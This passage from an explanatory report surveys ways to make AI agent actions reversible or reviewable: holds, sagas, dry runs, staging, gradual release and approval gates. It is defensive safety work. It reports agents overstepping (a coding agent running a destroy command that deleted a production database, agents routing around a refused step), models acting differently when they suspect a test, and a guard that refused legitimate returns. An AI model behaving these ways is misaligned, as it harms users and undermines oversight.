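- writes to sensitive files hidden inside a command
- messages that reveal a secret from the session
- commands that send out data derived from a secret
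- deletions of many files at once.

Without a defence, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45 cases. The existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand.

The comparison somewhat overstates Cordon's advantage. Each workflow faced only one of the nine defences, so 14 isn't what a company would get from using several together. Cordon's designers also wrote the workflows, and several of the risks closely match rules that Cordon checks. A risk that nobody has written a rule for could still get through. But Cordon didn't achieve its score by blocking ordinary work. The agent solved 90.0% of a set of harmless customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It solved every task in a command-line set either way.

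Discarding shadow changes also worked better than cleaning up with Git. In 15 trials where an agent took a bad step, Cordon left no stray changes and the task could always continue. Git's restore command typically left 73 differences, because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could never continue. Adding a command that removes untracked files let the task continue in 12 of the 15 trials.

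### What other systems can reverse

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. The system logs each operation with its reasons and a compensating action, and keeps a graph of how operations depend on each other. If a flight booking fails, the graph shows that the hotel must be cancelled too but a restaurant booking at home can stay. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensating actions when the workflow is set up, so they could contain mistakes that nobody notices until a failure.

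Kang and colleagues also tried a simplified version of SagaLLM's compensation method in their customer-service simulations. It raised the average score, which doesn't measure prevented harm, in 7 of 18 combinations of model and domain, but lowered it in every domain for the two strongest models.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents agents that repair faults in cloud systems. An undo agent keeps a stack of changes and reverses them if a measure of the system's condition gets worse. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), STRATUS's guarantee holds only if nobody else is changing the system, the undo actions restore the old state, and the risk of each transaction has a limit. The first condition is hard to meet in a busy company.

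*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides an agent's work into cycles of exploring, acting and checking. If a check fails, the system keeps that attempt's files out of the workspace and its text out of the agent's memory, then tries again. With one model, the paper's agent scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, while Claude Code scored 64.0%. On one group of tasks, leaving failed attempts in the files and memory lowered the agent's score from 90.0% to 78.3%. This supports isolating bad steps from later ones, but the tasks involved no payments or emails, so the tests don't show how the method handles either.

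| System | What it can reverse | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Steps with a working compensating action, such as bookings | Messages and other effects without an inverse |
| STRATUS | Its own changes to a cloud system | Changes without a faithful undo, or mixed with other people's |
| Agentic Transaction | Workspace files and memory from a failed attempt | Outside effects that nobody can compensate |
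| Atomix | Held effects before release, and steps with a compensating action | Held effects after release |
| Cordon | Changes in the shadow copy, and outbox entries before release | Released effects, and actions by tools it can't observe |

### The same mistake under three designs

Suppose a customer bought ten lamps for $400 and one arrived broken. A refund agent should pay back $40.

| Time | What the agent does |
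|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the order correctly |
| 10:01 | Marks all ten lamps as returned (the onset of drift) |
| 10:02 | Pays $400 by instant transfer |
| 10:03 | Emails the customer to confirm the $400 |
| 10:25 | An employee, alerted by a monitor, stops the agent |

If the actions execute immediately, all three mistakes have taken effect by 10:25. The employee has to find and correct the record by hand, ask the customer for $360 back, and explain the email.

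With a saga, the compensating steps don't start automatically, because no step has failed. If the company has kept these steps, the employee can run them at 10:25. They send a correction, request the $360 and restore the record, in that order. This saves time and makes a missed step less likely, but the transfer is final and the customer can refuse to return the money. The customer also has a written promise of $400 from the email.

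With held effects, the outcome depends on what the software waits for.

| Effect | Immediate execution | Saga, started at 10:25 | Held until no fault or conflict remains | Held for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Stays until someone corrects it | Restored | Stays until someone corrects it | Restored |
| $400 payment | Customer has it | Customer has it, and gets a request to return $360 | Customer has it | Never leaves |
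| Email | Customer has it | Customer has it, and gets a correction | Customer has it | Never leaves |

In the third design, the software finds at 10:04 that every call has worked and that no other agent is using the order, so it commits. The payment and the email go out 21 minutes before anyone stops the agent, so holding them has not helped the company. In the last design, the payment would have left at 10:32, so the employee can still cancel it.

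### Why the commit rule has to test intent

A bank and its software will process a payment of the wrong amount as a valid one, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that Atomix alone prevents this. They tested it on 22 transactions whose content was wrong although nothing had malfunctioned, and it committed all 22. When they added a content check before the commit, it committed none. They leave each company to write that check, which is the difficult part.

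STRATUS's test wouldn't help in the lamp case, because overpaying a customer doesn't make a server less healthy. Cordon's validation could include a rule about refunds, but none of the five risks in its tests resembles an ordinary payment that is too large.

A check on the refund also has to use information that the agent hasn't changed. If the agent wrote a returns record a minute earlier showing ten returned lamps, software that compares a refund for ten lamps with that record will approve it. The check would have to use the customer's original message, the warehouse's own count or the returns record as it stood before the transaction. Cordon's history of which result came from which could show that the refund depends on a record changed in the same task.

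Some mistakes leave no contradiction to detect. If a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order" and the agent cancels the wrong one, the record, the refund and the email are all consistent with each other and with the request. The only protections are to ask the customer which order they meant or to hold the effects long enough for someone to complain.

A hold that is too short protects very little. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) measured this for a related problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether a request has gone through and may send it twice. The original request took 90 seconds to arrive. When the software waited 60 seconds before checking and allowing a repeat, exactly one request was carried out in 43% of runs, compared with 99% when it waited 120 seconds. The delays in these tests were fixed and known, but a company has to guess how long its staff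 will take to notice drift.

Intent checks and holding queues work well together. An intent check can immediately release a $40 refund that matches the customer's message and leave a $400 refund in the queue for an hour. This keeps the queue short enough for someone to read.

### What holding effects costs

The software adds almost no delay. Atomix adds about eight millionths of a second to each step, while a typical tool call takes 0.05 to 10 seconds. Waiting for human approval adds far more. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured their 45 risky workflows with three ways of answering Cordon's requests for approval.

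| Answers to approval requests | Average time per task | Change | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | – | 162 |
| Approve everything | 31.4 s | +22.7% | 119 |
| Approve some, reject some | 31.1 s | +21.8% | 127 |
| Reject everything risky | 23.6 s | −7.5% | 125 |

The paper also reports that Cordon made tasks about a quarter faster, but that figure excludes time spent waiting for approval. Comparing task times with and without the wait suggests that it averaged about 12 seconds when everything was approved. A real employee who takes ten minutes to answer would turn a half-minute task into a ten-minute one. Some of the time saved also comes from cutting harmful tasks short, which wouldn't speed up an agent doing its job properly.

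Effects are harder to hold when the agent needs a real answer to them. When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a status showing that the message is queued. That is enough if the email is the last step. If the agent is emailing a customer to ask which address to use, it can't continue until the message has gone out and the customer has replied. A task with three such questions and a 30-minute hold on each takes at least an hour and a half, even if the customer answers instantly.

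The same happens when the agent needs a confirmation number from a bank or a ticket code from an airline. The software shouldn't make one up to keep the agent going, since the agent might pass it on to a customer. Errors also appear later. If an account number doesn't exist, the agent finds out only when the hold ends, and by then it may have taken several other steps that depend on the payment.

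Some services let a customer reserve something first and confirm it later, which gives an agent the reply it needs and the company using it time to notice a mistake. With card payments, for example, the bank approves or declines the charge at authorization, and the seller can still cancel before settlement. An agent that books flights could similarly use an airline's 24-hour reservation instead of buying a ticket immediately.

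A longer hold also leaves more time for circumstances to change. While a $40 refund waits, a colleague might pay it by hand, so the software has to check again before releasing it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, warn that a simple check for changes also blocks harmless actions. Their example is a data snapshot that an agent has found ready for use. A failed quality test changes the snapshot's version number, but so does a routine note in its audit record, and a check that looks only at the version number blocks the action in both cases. The refund software would do better to check whether anyone has already paid the customer than whether anyone has changed the order.

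Someone also has to decide how much work belongs in one transaction. If it covers only a single call, the check can't detect a harmful combination like the log and the chat message. A transaction that covers a whole day's work delays every effect until the evening, and one mistake can hold up or discard everything else. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest group of steps that must succeed or fail together. For the refund agent, that means the record, the payment and the email for one customer, so a mistake with one refund doesn't delay the next.

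## Dry runs and staging environments

A hold prevents a loss only if someone finds the mistake before the hold ends. A company can also look for mistakes before the agent acts by using a dry run, an emulator or a staging environment, which people often confuse. Suppose an agent is about to delete some customer accounts. In a dry run, the real database identifies the accounts the command would delete but deletes none. An emulator is a program, sometimes a language model, that imitates the database and replies "3 accounts deleted" even though no database exists. In a staging environment, the agent deletes the accounts from a copy of the database.

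| Method | What it reveals before the irreversible step | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Which real objects the action would change at that moment | Whether anyone wants those changes, what changes after the preview, effects in other systems |
| Emulator | Which actions the agent tends to choose, including harmful ones | What the real tool would do where the imitation is wrong |
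| Staging environment | What happens when software executes the action, including errors and knock-on effects | Anything that depends on a difference between the copy and the original |

None of these methods makes the real action reversible.

### A preview that lists 415 deletions

A user asks an agent to delete three accounts that engineers created for testing. All three have names like "Test user 1", so the agent writes a command that deletes every customer whose name contains the letters "test". The command also matches Giulia Testa, Contest Media and 410 other real customers. To preview it, the agent asks the database to list the matching accounts instead of deleting them:

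unintended deletions = planned deletions − intended deletions = 415 − 3 = 412

The preview protects those 412 customers only if a person or program compares it with what the user wanted. If the agent reads "415 rows" and carries on, the customers lose their accounts. A person who expects three deletions will probably notice 415, but could easily miss a single extra one.

A program can do the comparison more reliably if it has the intended deletions in a form it can check, such as a list of the three account numbers. It blocks the command if any planned deletion isn't on the list. A limit of ten deletions per command would also stop this mistake, but it would still let the agent delete three wrong accounts. As with the check on the lamp refund, the list has to come from a source that the agent hasn't influenced, such as the user.

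A preview can also be incomplete. The list of matching customers doesn't show that the database will delete their orders too. Engineers could find this out by running the command inside a transaction, counting the rows deleted from each table, and rolling back. But if the database is set up to email each customer whose account it deletes, the test might send 415 emails.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, originally did dry runs on the user's own computer, which skipped the server's checks. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a newer version in which the server fills in default values, applies the company's rules and returns the result without storing it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends this method for checking settings before a change. The Kubernetes server refuses a dry run unless every extension that helps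 process the request has declared that it causes no side effects during dry runs, but a wrong declaration could still allow a real side effect.

### A preview that helped, and one that nobody checked

The program Terraform creates and deletes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program's preview reads the current state of existing objects, compares the description with Terraform's record of them and lists the changes needed.

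In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run both Terraform's preview of a change and the change itself. He recalls in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) that he saw a long list of resources Terraform was going to create, although they already existed. He had switched computers and left Terraform's record of those resources on the old one. He cancelled the change, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

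While the agent was cleaning up the duplicates, Grigorev gave it the files from his old computer. The agent replaced the current record with the older one, which listed a live platform for online courses, and then ran Terraform's destroy command. Grigorev thought this would remove only the duplicates and didn't stop it. The command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of coursework and its automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

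Grigorev lost the database because nobody compared the second command's planned deletions with the list of duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake had already produced a visible warning, and Grigorev had acted on it. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

### When the real state changes after the preview

Suppose the agent in the earlier example corrects its command, and at 10:00 the preview lists only the three test accounts. At 10:05 a salesperson turns one of them into a real customer's account. At 10:10 the agent deletes all three, relying on a preview that was correct at 10:00 but is now out of date.

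HashiCorp warns that other changes can alter what a plan does, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save a plan and later carry it out exactly. A reply to kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the saved plan includes the serial number of the record it was based on, and Terraform rejects the plan if the number has changed. The number tracks Terraform's own record, so it doesn't change when someone edits a server by hand. The check can also reject a plan when the record's content looks the same, which is why kansberry started the thread.

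A commit guard is a check of this kind that the software runs as the change takes effect. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng and colleagues compared several guards on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In most trials, another program made a change just before the agent's write, and only some of these changes made the action unsafe. The researchers tested each guard on 3,520 decisions on a real PostgreSQL database, including 1,600 with a harmless change.

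| Guard | What it checks | Unsafe writes, all decisions | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check before the write | Whether the action is still safe, a moment too early | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | Whether anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version number | Whether this record has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
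| Conditions | Whether the facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than no guard because the test forced every change into the gap between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, that check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes. The risk therefore depends on the length of the gap. A program can check and write within a millisecond, but a person may take ten minutes to read a preview.

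The condition guard only protects against dangers that somebody has described. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that its conditions left out, and it missed all five. In one of them, another job started using a file that the agent was about to delete. The version guard caught three of the five because the record itself had changed, but it missed the other two, including the file in use, because those changes were stored elsewhere. For an irreversible action, using both guards may be worth the additional unnecessary blocks.

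The version number also has to come from ordinary software, because language models can copy it incorrectly. When three small models copied the number into their own requests, 4.9% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. One of them, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its requests, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record. There were no unsafe writes when ordinary software stored the number.

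Zheng and colleagues also tested what agents do after an action is blocked, in cases where retrying was never safe. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried 48.2% of the time. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, agents retried 1.6% of the time. These tests used small open models and a fixed mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages may differ in a company's own systems.

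### Emulated tools

ToolEmu (2024) was an early emulated sandbox for testing agents, in which GPT-4 simulated the tools by generating a plausible reply to each call. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu covered 311 tools in 144 test cases and took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reported failures that reviewers didn't confirm, not the share of safe runs that ToolEmu wrongly flagged.

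Few later benchmarks use a language model to imitate the tools. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 use isolated sandboxes with structured tools, four run real tools in containers (isolated software environments), one uses live systems and one uses a language model. Agents consistently show more unsafe behaviour in more realistic benchmarks than in less realistic ones that test similar risks, so a good result with imitation tools may overstate an agent's safety.

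Recent systems vary in how much they simulate. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) simulates all its tools in memory and uses no real services or credentials, so nothing an agent does can cause damage outside the simulation. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks its simulation of the office app Lark against 50 recorded interactions with the real app. The simulation's replies resembled the real ones about three times as closely as those of a version based only on the documentation. The documentation-only version tended to return generic error messages. *AgentCanary* (2026) runs real commands in an isolated Linux container and simulates only outside services such as email, so it is close to a staging environment.

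Language models often fail to predict what a tool call will change, so asking one is a poor substitute for a dry run when the tool doesn't offer one. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the complete state before a call and the tool's code, and asked what the call would change. The models were right at least 99% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something did. For calls that changed five things, no model was right more than 4% of the time.

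These errors are hard to notice. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes still included a correct reply from the imitated tool. An emulator could correctly report "3 accounts deleted" but omit the orders deleted with them. The scoring was strict (a single wrong timestamp counted as a failure), and the models answered without extended reasoning. Still, such predictions are a poor basis for approving an irreversible action.

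### How staging fails

A staging environment is a copy of the real system in which commands actually run, so engineers can see, for example, that deleting accounts also deletes their orders. This is safe only if nothing in the copy can affect the original. If a settings file in the staging environment still contains the real payment key, for instance, a test payment moves real money.

Several incidents described earlier happened because systems were poorly separated. The agent at PocketOS had access to the production database, Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations left models connected to the internet, and one developer's test copy contained links to his live files. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Staging should have its own account, and credentials that the real system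 rejects. Telling an agent that it is in a test doesn't separate the systems, and may make the agent less careful if the claim is false.

Staging also fails if the copy differs from production in a way that matters. Suppose the staging database holds 50 invented customers, none of whom has "test" in their name. The faulty command passes because it deletes only the three test accounts there, but it then deletes 415 accounts in production. Settings can also differ, so a deletion that someone can undo in staging is permanent in production if only the staging bucket has versioning turned on.

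Running the faulty command on a fresh copy of the real data would have exposed the problem. Grigorev now has AWS build a new database from the production backup every night to check that the backup works, and a copy like that could also be used for staging. However, it would contain real customers' details, so it would need the same protection as the original, and an agent testing an email tool on it could email those customers.

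The third problem is that an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier findings that leading models, when asked, can distinguish tests from real use with well above chance accuracy. Adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, which is evidence that this awareness affects behaviour. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

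In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test in its written reasoning, compared with 39% when it didn't. The two other open-weight models with visible reasoning showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, and the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is easiest to see. *SayDo* itself finds no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be correct, but it guessed that the test was looking for it to pour the liquid and did so.

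Suspicion of being tested was also fairly rare, appearing in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes where the model controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek's model, and none appeared in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

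A company can avoid part of this problem by testing the command instead of the agent. If ordinary software then runs the exact command that passed in staging, the agent cannot choose a different one in production. This works for a single database change, but not for an agent that answers new customers every day. The company has to monitor that agent in real use.

### Gradual release

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a refund agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, and a faulty update makes it send 5% of them to the wrong account by instant transfer. After three days, the accounting department discovers the fault and stops the agent.

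| Release plan | Wrong payments before discovery |
|---|---|
| All customers at once | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| 1% for one day, then all customers | 1 + 2 × 100 = 201 |
| 1% for four days | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The 1% stage has to last longer than the detection delay, or the company will expand the release before it knows about the fault. If the stage is long enough, the number of mistaken payments falls from 300 to three, but those three still can't be reversed.

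Starting with a small release helps less if the alarm depends on the number of mistakes instead of a fixed delay. Suppose customers complain immediately and the company reacts to the fifth complaint. That takes 72 minutes with a full release and five days with a 1% release, but the agent has made five wrong payments in both cases. If switching off the update takes another 12 hours, however, the agent makes about 50 more wrong payments in the full release, compared with an average of half a payment in the 1% release.

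Rare faults can also go unnoticed in a small group. In three days, 1% of customers generate 60 refunds, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake if 5% of refunds go wrong. If only one refund in 1,000 goes wrong, there is a 94% chance that all 60 are fine. The company would need about 3,000 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing that fault, which would take 150 days with 1% of customers. Expanding to 10% after the first few days would shorten this to about 15 days, but would expose more customers to undetected faults.

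The limit also applies only to mistakes that affect one customer at a time. An agent that serves 1% of customers but can write to the database that all customers share can delete everyone's records with a single command.

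## Actions that cannot be made reversible

A backup can restore customer records that an agent has deleted, but it can't help if the agent has emailed them to a stranger. A hold or a dry run might stop the email before it is sent, but afterward neither a rollback nor a compensating action can restore the customers' privacy. The same problem arises with physical changes, copies that spread beyond the owner's reach, and decisions that outsiders make because of what the agent did.

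### What the techniques leave over

If an agent publishes a company's price list too early, restoring a checkpoint can't erase what readers have learned. Compensation fails too, because the company may never find out how much the disclosure cost it. A competitor could use the list to underbid the company for years without revealing why.

An agent's error can also have a lasting effect when someone relies on it to make a decision, such as when a manager signs a lease because of a wrong sales figure. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, warns that changes may be hard to reverse if they create obligations such as a contract or a sale. Money can often make up for a bad lease, but not for a treatment that a patient skipped because an agent reported the wrong test result.

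Reversing a command may not reverse its physical effects. If an agent turns off a laboratory freezer overnight, someone can turn it back on, but the samples will have thawed. Waghmare and Sufi put physical changes in R3 because people can often repair them, but a sample that nobody can replace belongs in R4.

Owners keep more control over some copies than others. A leaked password stops working once the owner changes it, but anyone with a copy of published code can run it without the owner's permission. The same is true of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't shut it down.

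In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. A developer can then ask websites to remove the file but can't find everyone who has a copy. Encrypting a file before sending it gives the owner some control, provided the key isn't sent with it.

### When one action is enough

The damage from a reversible action stops growing once someone undoes the action, but a dangerous file that other people have can keep causing harm long after the agent has stopped. Lasting effects like this therefore account for most of the worst possible outcomes. A reversible action can also contribute to a catastrophe if it does permanent harm before someone undoes it, for example by shutting down a hospital's systems during an emergency.

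If a single action is enough to cause the catastrophe, the average number of such actions matters less than whether the first one comes before the stop. Suppose a drifting agent takes irreversible actions at a constant rate *r*, and people stop drifting agents at a constant rate *s*. In any short moment, the chances of the two events are proportional to r and s, so:

chance that an irreversible action comes before the stop = r / (r + s)

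An agent that takes six actions a minute, of which 0.8% are irreversible, has a rate of r = 0.048 a minute. If the average exposure time is 30 minutes, s = 1/30:

0.048 / (0.048 + 0.0333) = 59%

This is lower than the 76% for incidents that last exactly 30 minutes, because with a constant stopping rate many incidents are much shorter.

Halving the average exposure time halves the expected number of irreversible actions, but it reduces the chance that at least one occurs only from 59% to 42%. To reduce that chance to 1%, someone would have to stop the agent within 13 seconds on average.

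Most of the irreversible actions in this calculation would be ordinary emails. If only one in 1,000 were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.14% per incident. For such rare actions the formula is close to r/s, so halving the exposure time almost halves the risk. But after 500 incidents, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 50%.

The formula also assumes that the agent's drift doesn't begin with the irreversible action. If the first drifted action is the catastrophic one, the chance that it takes effect is 100% however quickly someone responds, unless a check or a hold comes first.

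In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine late intervention on a much larger scale. They divide a response into four steps: detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. Automatic limits can act before anyone understands the cause. But once the effects have reached other systems, stopping the source may only prevent further damage. They argue that in a sufficiently vulnerable system, one action could start a cascade that continues without the AI. For example, a communications failure could delay repair crews, prolonging the failure.

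They treat the chance of a catastrophe separately from the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards:

chance of a catastrophe with permanent loss = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the probability that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. In an invented example with a 2% chance of catastrophe and a Q of 0.95, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of these outcomes is 0.1%. Raising Q to 0.975 would halve that figure, as would halving the chance of catastrophe.

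The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't estimate any of these probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that stories about AI causing extinction often go beyond the evidence and that industries such as aviation and nuclear energy have learned to manage serious hazards. They also note that showing a failure can spread falls far short of showing that humanity could never recover from it. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on an off switch alone, but it doesn't show that today's agents can start such a cascade.

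### Asking for approval only where no undo exists

Stopping an agent can't reverse these actions, so a company may want a person to approve them beforehand. Gating by reversibility, which means asking for approval only when nobody could undo the action, should require far fewer requests than asking about every change.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form of approval gate in which deny rules block the most dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

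That drop did not appear in the recorded runs Waghmare and Sufi used to test their disclosure rule. Their full gate combines that rule with approval for anything rated R2 or higher. The table includes two more rules they tested on the same runs.

| Rule for when to ask | Attack actions that need approval (of 29) | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
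| Every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility, with web requests as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| By reversibility, with web requests as possible disclosures | 29 | 1,904 |

The gate's advantage depends on treating web requests as possible disclosures. Without that assumption, it caught no more attacks than the rule that asks about every change, and it asked only four fewer times.

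Almost every action that changed something in these tasks therefore needed approval under either rule. Making more actions reversible barely helped. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated copying a file before the agent added text to it, the harmless runs needed only one fewer approval request in total. The gate might avoid more requests in programming, where most of an agent's edits are to files with a version history.

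The attackers succeeded in 47 runs, but Waghmare and Sufi left out 18 because they couldn't identify which action was responsible. The result for the remaining 29 therefore doesn't mean that the gate would catch every attack.

### POLAR: refusing calls without an undo

POLAR, which Kang and colleagues designed for small models, refuses a call outright if its search for an undo scores too low. It checks its rules against a record of the current state, which it rebuilds at every turn from the database and the agent's completed calls. The rules are of five types:

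| What the rule says about the call | Score |
|---|---|
| Another call is its exact inverse | w |
| Someone can reverse it under a certain condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another call partly makes up for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the rule author's confidence in the rule, from 0 to 1. If *w* is 0.95 and a cancellation loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This is above the 0.80 threshold, so the call goes ahead.

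Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on six models in three customer-service domains, with 150 runs for each combination. On airline tasks, the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, including a drop from 0.46 to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B. POLAR often refused to process returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

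Another test casts doubt on whether POLAR's search for ways to undo changes explains the airline gains. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that allowed only changes with exact inverses blocked almost all of them. With Qwen3-8B, this version still raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The weaker models may have done better simply because the software let them make fewer changes.

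Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm a call instead of refusing it, but they withheld its comparative results because their records conflicted.

### Approval fatigue

An approval step offers no protection if people approve everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt might show only "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

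These reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report a refusal that prevented damage. But other research also suggests that people stop reading the prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when rushed.

The risk depends heavily on the quality of review. If reviewers refuse 90% of the irreversible actions that a drifting agent requests, r in the earlier example falls to 0.0048, and the chance that at least one is carried out falls from 59% to 13%. If tired reviewers refuse only half, the chance falls only to 42%.

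Approval fatigue is a reason to ask users for approval less often, but they have few good ways to arrange that. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative in commercial agents is often a language model that reviews actions, and users may have little or no control over it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several approaches to approval. Only screening that adapts to the risk of each action is claimed to be both secure and undemanding for users, and the paper found no such system in commercial use.

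Better prompts can help when a person has to approve an action. IMDA describes how CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complex commands in plain language, including their side effects. IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves every request within two seconds, the company has reason to suspect that the reviewer isn't reading them.

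### Wrong labels and combinations of steps

Gating by reversibility fails if the software classifies an irreversible action as reversible. The disagreements between tool labels described earlier show how easily this can happen. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI assistant recommended R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option to write the results to a file. Their classifier gave the expected class in all 738 automated checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks couldn't reveal a wrong rule.

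POLAR has the same weakness. If the person who writes the rules records how to cancel an order but forgets that placing the order also sends an email, POLAR may let the call through. A company can reduce this risk by requiring approval for unknown tools, as Waghmare and Sufi do, but then people have to review more requests.

Actions that are each labeled correctly can still be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent makes an empty folder public and later moves a salary list into it. Each step is reversible and discloses nothing on its own, but together they publish the salaries. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

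Checks that consider earlier steps can catch some of these combinations, as the tests of Cordon and of Waghmare and Sufi's disclosure rule showed, but only the kinds someone has written a rule for.

Refusing one step may also not be enough to prevent an outcome, because agents often look for another way to complete the task. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* could experience this as overreach when they objected to the action's purpose. For example, if a user refuses to let an agent email a file, the agent might upload it to a shared folder instead. The refusal therefore has to cover the outcome (sharing the file) as well as the tool (email).

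### Whether undo features invite more autonomy

If people believe they can undo anything, they may supervise agents less closely. No study appears to have measured whether undo features have this effect. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code work without manual approval more often, but its figures don't show whether being able to undo its changes was a reason.

At least one company has used reversibility to justify giving an AI agent more autonomy. IMDA describes how an IT support agent at Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorts requests by severity, reversibility and how practical it is for a person to review each step.

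| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, low severity and "fully reversible" | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer once the user confirms |
| 30%, moderate severity and partly reversible | Correcting links between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10%, high severity and hard to reverse | Security changes, live deployments | Nothing |

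It is reasonable to give an agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to undo, but this becomes dangerous when an undo reverses less than people think. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an engineer can withdraw it, but that person may have read everything in the folder before the next biweekly audit. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access in R3, so their gate would require approval for some of the requests that Dayos automates.

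*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether someone can recover from an action. This could make users more careful about irreversible actions, or less careful about other actions. A prompt would be less likely to mislead users if it lists what undo can't reverse, for example "Undo restores the file but does not recall emails already sent."

### How published guidance uses reversibility

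Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit organisation with authors from companies, universities and civil society, names three factors that determine how closely to monitor an agent:

- **Stakes**: how serious a failure could be.
- **Reversibility**: how easily someone can correct or undo it.
- **Affordances**: what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

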